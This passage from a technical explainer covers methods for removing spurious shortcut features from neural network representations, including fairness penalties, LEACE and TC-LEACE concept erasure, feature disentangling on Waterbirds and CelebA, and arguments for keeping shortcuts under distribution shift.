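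The probe could also still predict gender from the features, even though the measured distance between the group averages had fallen almost to zero. It scored 72.2%, compared with about 60% for always answering "woman". Equal averages do not imply equal distributions. If a feature is 0 for every red digit and +1 or −1 with equal probability for green ones, its average is the same for both colours, but its square reveals the colour. The distance also depends on scale, so shrinking every feature would lower the penalty without removing any information.

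A fresh head was not always more robust when gender was harder to read from the features. With the penalty, a gender probe scored only 67.5% on the encoder from last-layer retraining, compared with 72.2% on GroupDRO's, but the fresh biased head on the first encoder scored just 44.4%. This supports the researchers' caution that gender may not explain all of the fresh heads' errors.

The lower scores for lipstick and make-up are a drawback if a later task needs those attributes. Both correlate strongly with gender in CelebA, so their probes may have relied partly on gender information. But scores also fell for some attributes with little connection to gender. When Deng and colleagues combined the penalty with DebiAN, another debiasing method, the probe for an open mouth lost 13.2 points, although that attribute's correlation with gender is only 0.10.

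The penalty also had mixed results when the encoders were reused to recognise smiles. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.6% for GroupDRO but fell from 71.3% to 68.0% for Just Train Twice.

Continued ERM training on the biased data removed almost all of GroupDRO's benefit. The penalty was no longer active and gender still helped to predict hair colour, so training could rebuild the shortcut. Last-layer retraining kept more of its advantage (63.5% instead of 43.7%), but the standard deviation over three runs was 12.7 points.

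A penalty based on features can be zero without the shortcut being removed from them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the differences between group averages within a class. Its penalty multiplies the size of this difference by how closely the head's weights align with it. On the encoder (*g*, *c*) with the head (0.5, 0), the penalty on the shortcut is zero because the head ignores colour. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for GroupDRO, but these accuracies are compatible with a shortcut that is still in the features.

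### Erasing the shortcut after training

Erasure edits the encoder's output and leaves the encoder unchanged. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average squared change to the features that stops every linear classifier from detecting a chosen attribute. No linear predictor of the attribute can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this holds if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently, if every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.

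The edit has a closed formula and needs no training by gradient descent:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*x*]).

Here *W* whitens the centred features, *P* keeps only their component along the direction that covaries with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original features.

In the two-feature example, colour has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.35 with shape in the pooled training data. The formula therefore subtracts 0.35*c* from the first feature and *c* from the second, so (*g*, *c*) becomes (*g* − 0.35*c*, 0). On balanced data the covariance is zero, so LEACE leaves (*g*, 0).

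| | LEACE fitted on pooled training data | LEACE fitted on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining feature | *g* − 0.35*c* | *g* |
| Covariance with colour, pooled training data | 0 | 0.35 |
| Covariance with colour, reversed test | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Colour read by a nonlinear probe, balanced data | 100% | 50% |

The feature in the middle column passes the linear test on the data used to fit the eraser, but it still contains colour. It takes the values 0.65 and 1.35 for one shape and −0.65 and −1.35 for the other, and each value corresponds to one colour, so a nonlinear probe can identify the colour every time. In the reversed test, the feature's covariance with colour is larger than it would be for shape alone, because the eraser has mixed colour into the shape feature.

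The edit still provides some protection. A fresh head fitted by least squares on the pooled training data gives the score 0.29*g* − 0.10*c*, whose sign always follows shape. Its accuracy is 75% both in training and in the reversed test, where a fresh head on the original features would fall to 10%. But repainting a digit changes the score by 0.20, in the opposite direction from before.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the short biographies labelled with profession and gender, using features from a frozen BERT encoder. After erasure, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between the shares of women and men correctly assigned to a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased features, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap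 to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though no linear probe could detect gender across the data as a whole.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result that may explain this. If the label and the attribute are correlated, erasing the attribute over the whole data set must either destroy the linear information about the label or leave the attribute linearly readable among examples with the same label. For example, suppose the average of a feature, such as shape, depends only on the label. Its averages for the two colours still differ by 0.7 in the pooled training data, because colour predicts the label. LEACE has to cancel this difference, so it subtracts 0.35*c*, and digits with the same label then have different averages depending on their colour.

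He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes only the covariance between the features and the attribute within each class. On the pooled training data of the two-feature example, it turns (*g*, *c*) into (*g*, 0.35*g*). Both resulting features depend only on shape, so the variant gives the right answer here without balanced data. It needs task and shortcut labels for fitting, but not when applied to new inputs.

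Their main application is privacy, but one of their examples is also a known shortcut. Classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, can rely on the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. In their data from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe for it did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, but left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE had.

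Both erasers guarantee equal averages only on the data used to fit them. He and colleagues show that on new data, the squared error in the averages grows with the ratio of features to examples. This matters for data sets such as Waterbirds, where one combination of bird and background is very rare.

Neither guarantee covers nonlinear probes. If an encoder outputs *g* and *gc*, LEACE would not change those outputs on balanced data, and a nonlinear probe could still fully recover colour. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

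### Which features and layers to edit

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried deleting the individual features that represent the shortcut, using Waterbirds and a frozen ImageNet encoder. They measured how much each of the encoder's 2,048 features responded to the bird and to the background, then fitted new heads on the biased training data.

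| Features given to the new head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features | 60.2% |
| The 100 features most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| Core part after a learned linear separation | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of that core part | 81.7% |

Selecting features helped only a little, because many of them mixed information about the bird and the background. The linear separation worked better. It divides the features into one part that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one that holds the rest, and it penalises dependence between the first two. The researchers trained it on data rebalanced by repeating examples until every combination of bird and background was equally common, because on the biased data the method would have penalised the real correlation between bird and background.

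The best result is close to the 82.9% from heads fitted on unbiased data with all the features, so separation made a head trained on biased data nearly as robust as one trained on unbiased data. But anyone with the labels needed for separation could more simply balance the head's training data directly. Changing the features is mainly useful when other people will later fit heads without those labels.

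Since earlier layers may still contain the shortcut, Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, starting with the first because each edit changes the input to later layers. They tested this on language models by erasing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. Erasing information throughout a network can thus greatly worsen its predictions if its task depends on that information.

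Wang and Lu (November 2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. They ran a network on an image with the cue and on a matching image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the first image's activations at the cue's location with those from the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the cue-free one. Because this does not erase the cue from the whole representation, the result does not show that removal fails altogether.

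In early layers, this swap reversed most of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of cases on Waterbirds and a similar data set, UrbanCars, the swap had little effect after a certain point, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue had spread to other locations. This suggests that deleting a shortcut only where it appears in the image may not be enough, but it does not show that LEACE or a similar edit to the entire last layer would fail.

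Wang and Lu also trained a module that resets the features at the cue's location, at a layer chosen for each image, before the cue has spread too far. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when it used the same layer for all images. The module requires the cue's location in each new image, so it cannot handle unknown shortcuts.

### Reasons to keep a shortcut

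Matching features across environments can make predictions worse when label proportions differ. If 50% of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another, a classifier using matched features must predict positives at the same rate in both, so its error rates in the two environments add up to at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound of this kind. They also show that matching the features and achieving a low error in the original environment do not guarantee a low error in the new one. In Colored MNIST, for example, the distribution of colours stays the same in the test, but their link to the label reverses. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states that, as a consequence of the lower bound, aligning the features better makes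 the combined error worse when label proportions differ. Matching features within each class avoids this problem but requires labels, or good estimates of them, in the new environment.

Removing the shortcut also discards information that could be useful if one knew how the shortcut behaved in the new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes using predictions from the stable features to learn, without new labels, how to use the unstable ones.

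The two-feature model shows how this can work. Suppose we know from training that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so E[*gy*] = 0.5. In a batch of unlabelled images from the reversed test, shape and colour match only 30% of the time, so E[*gc*] = −0.4. If the two are independent given the label, then

E[*cy*] = E[*gc*] / E[*gy*] = −0.4 / 0.5 = −0.8.

Colour must therefore agree with the label only 10% of the time in this batch. Predicting the opposite of the label associated with each colour gives 90% accuracy, but accuracy cannot exceed 75% if the encoder has removed colour.

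This advantage depends on a batch of images from the same environment. Shape must also be as reliable there as in training, and shape and colour must be independent given the label. If the batch mixes images from several hospitals, for example, the estimate reflects only their average, and the adjusted classifier could be badly wrong at some of them.
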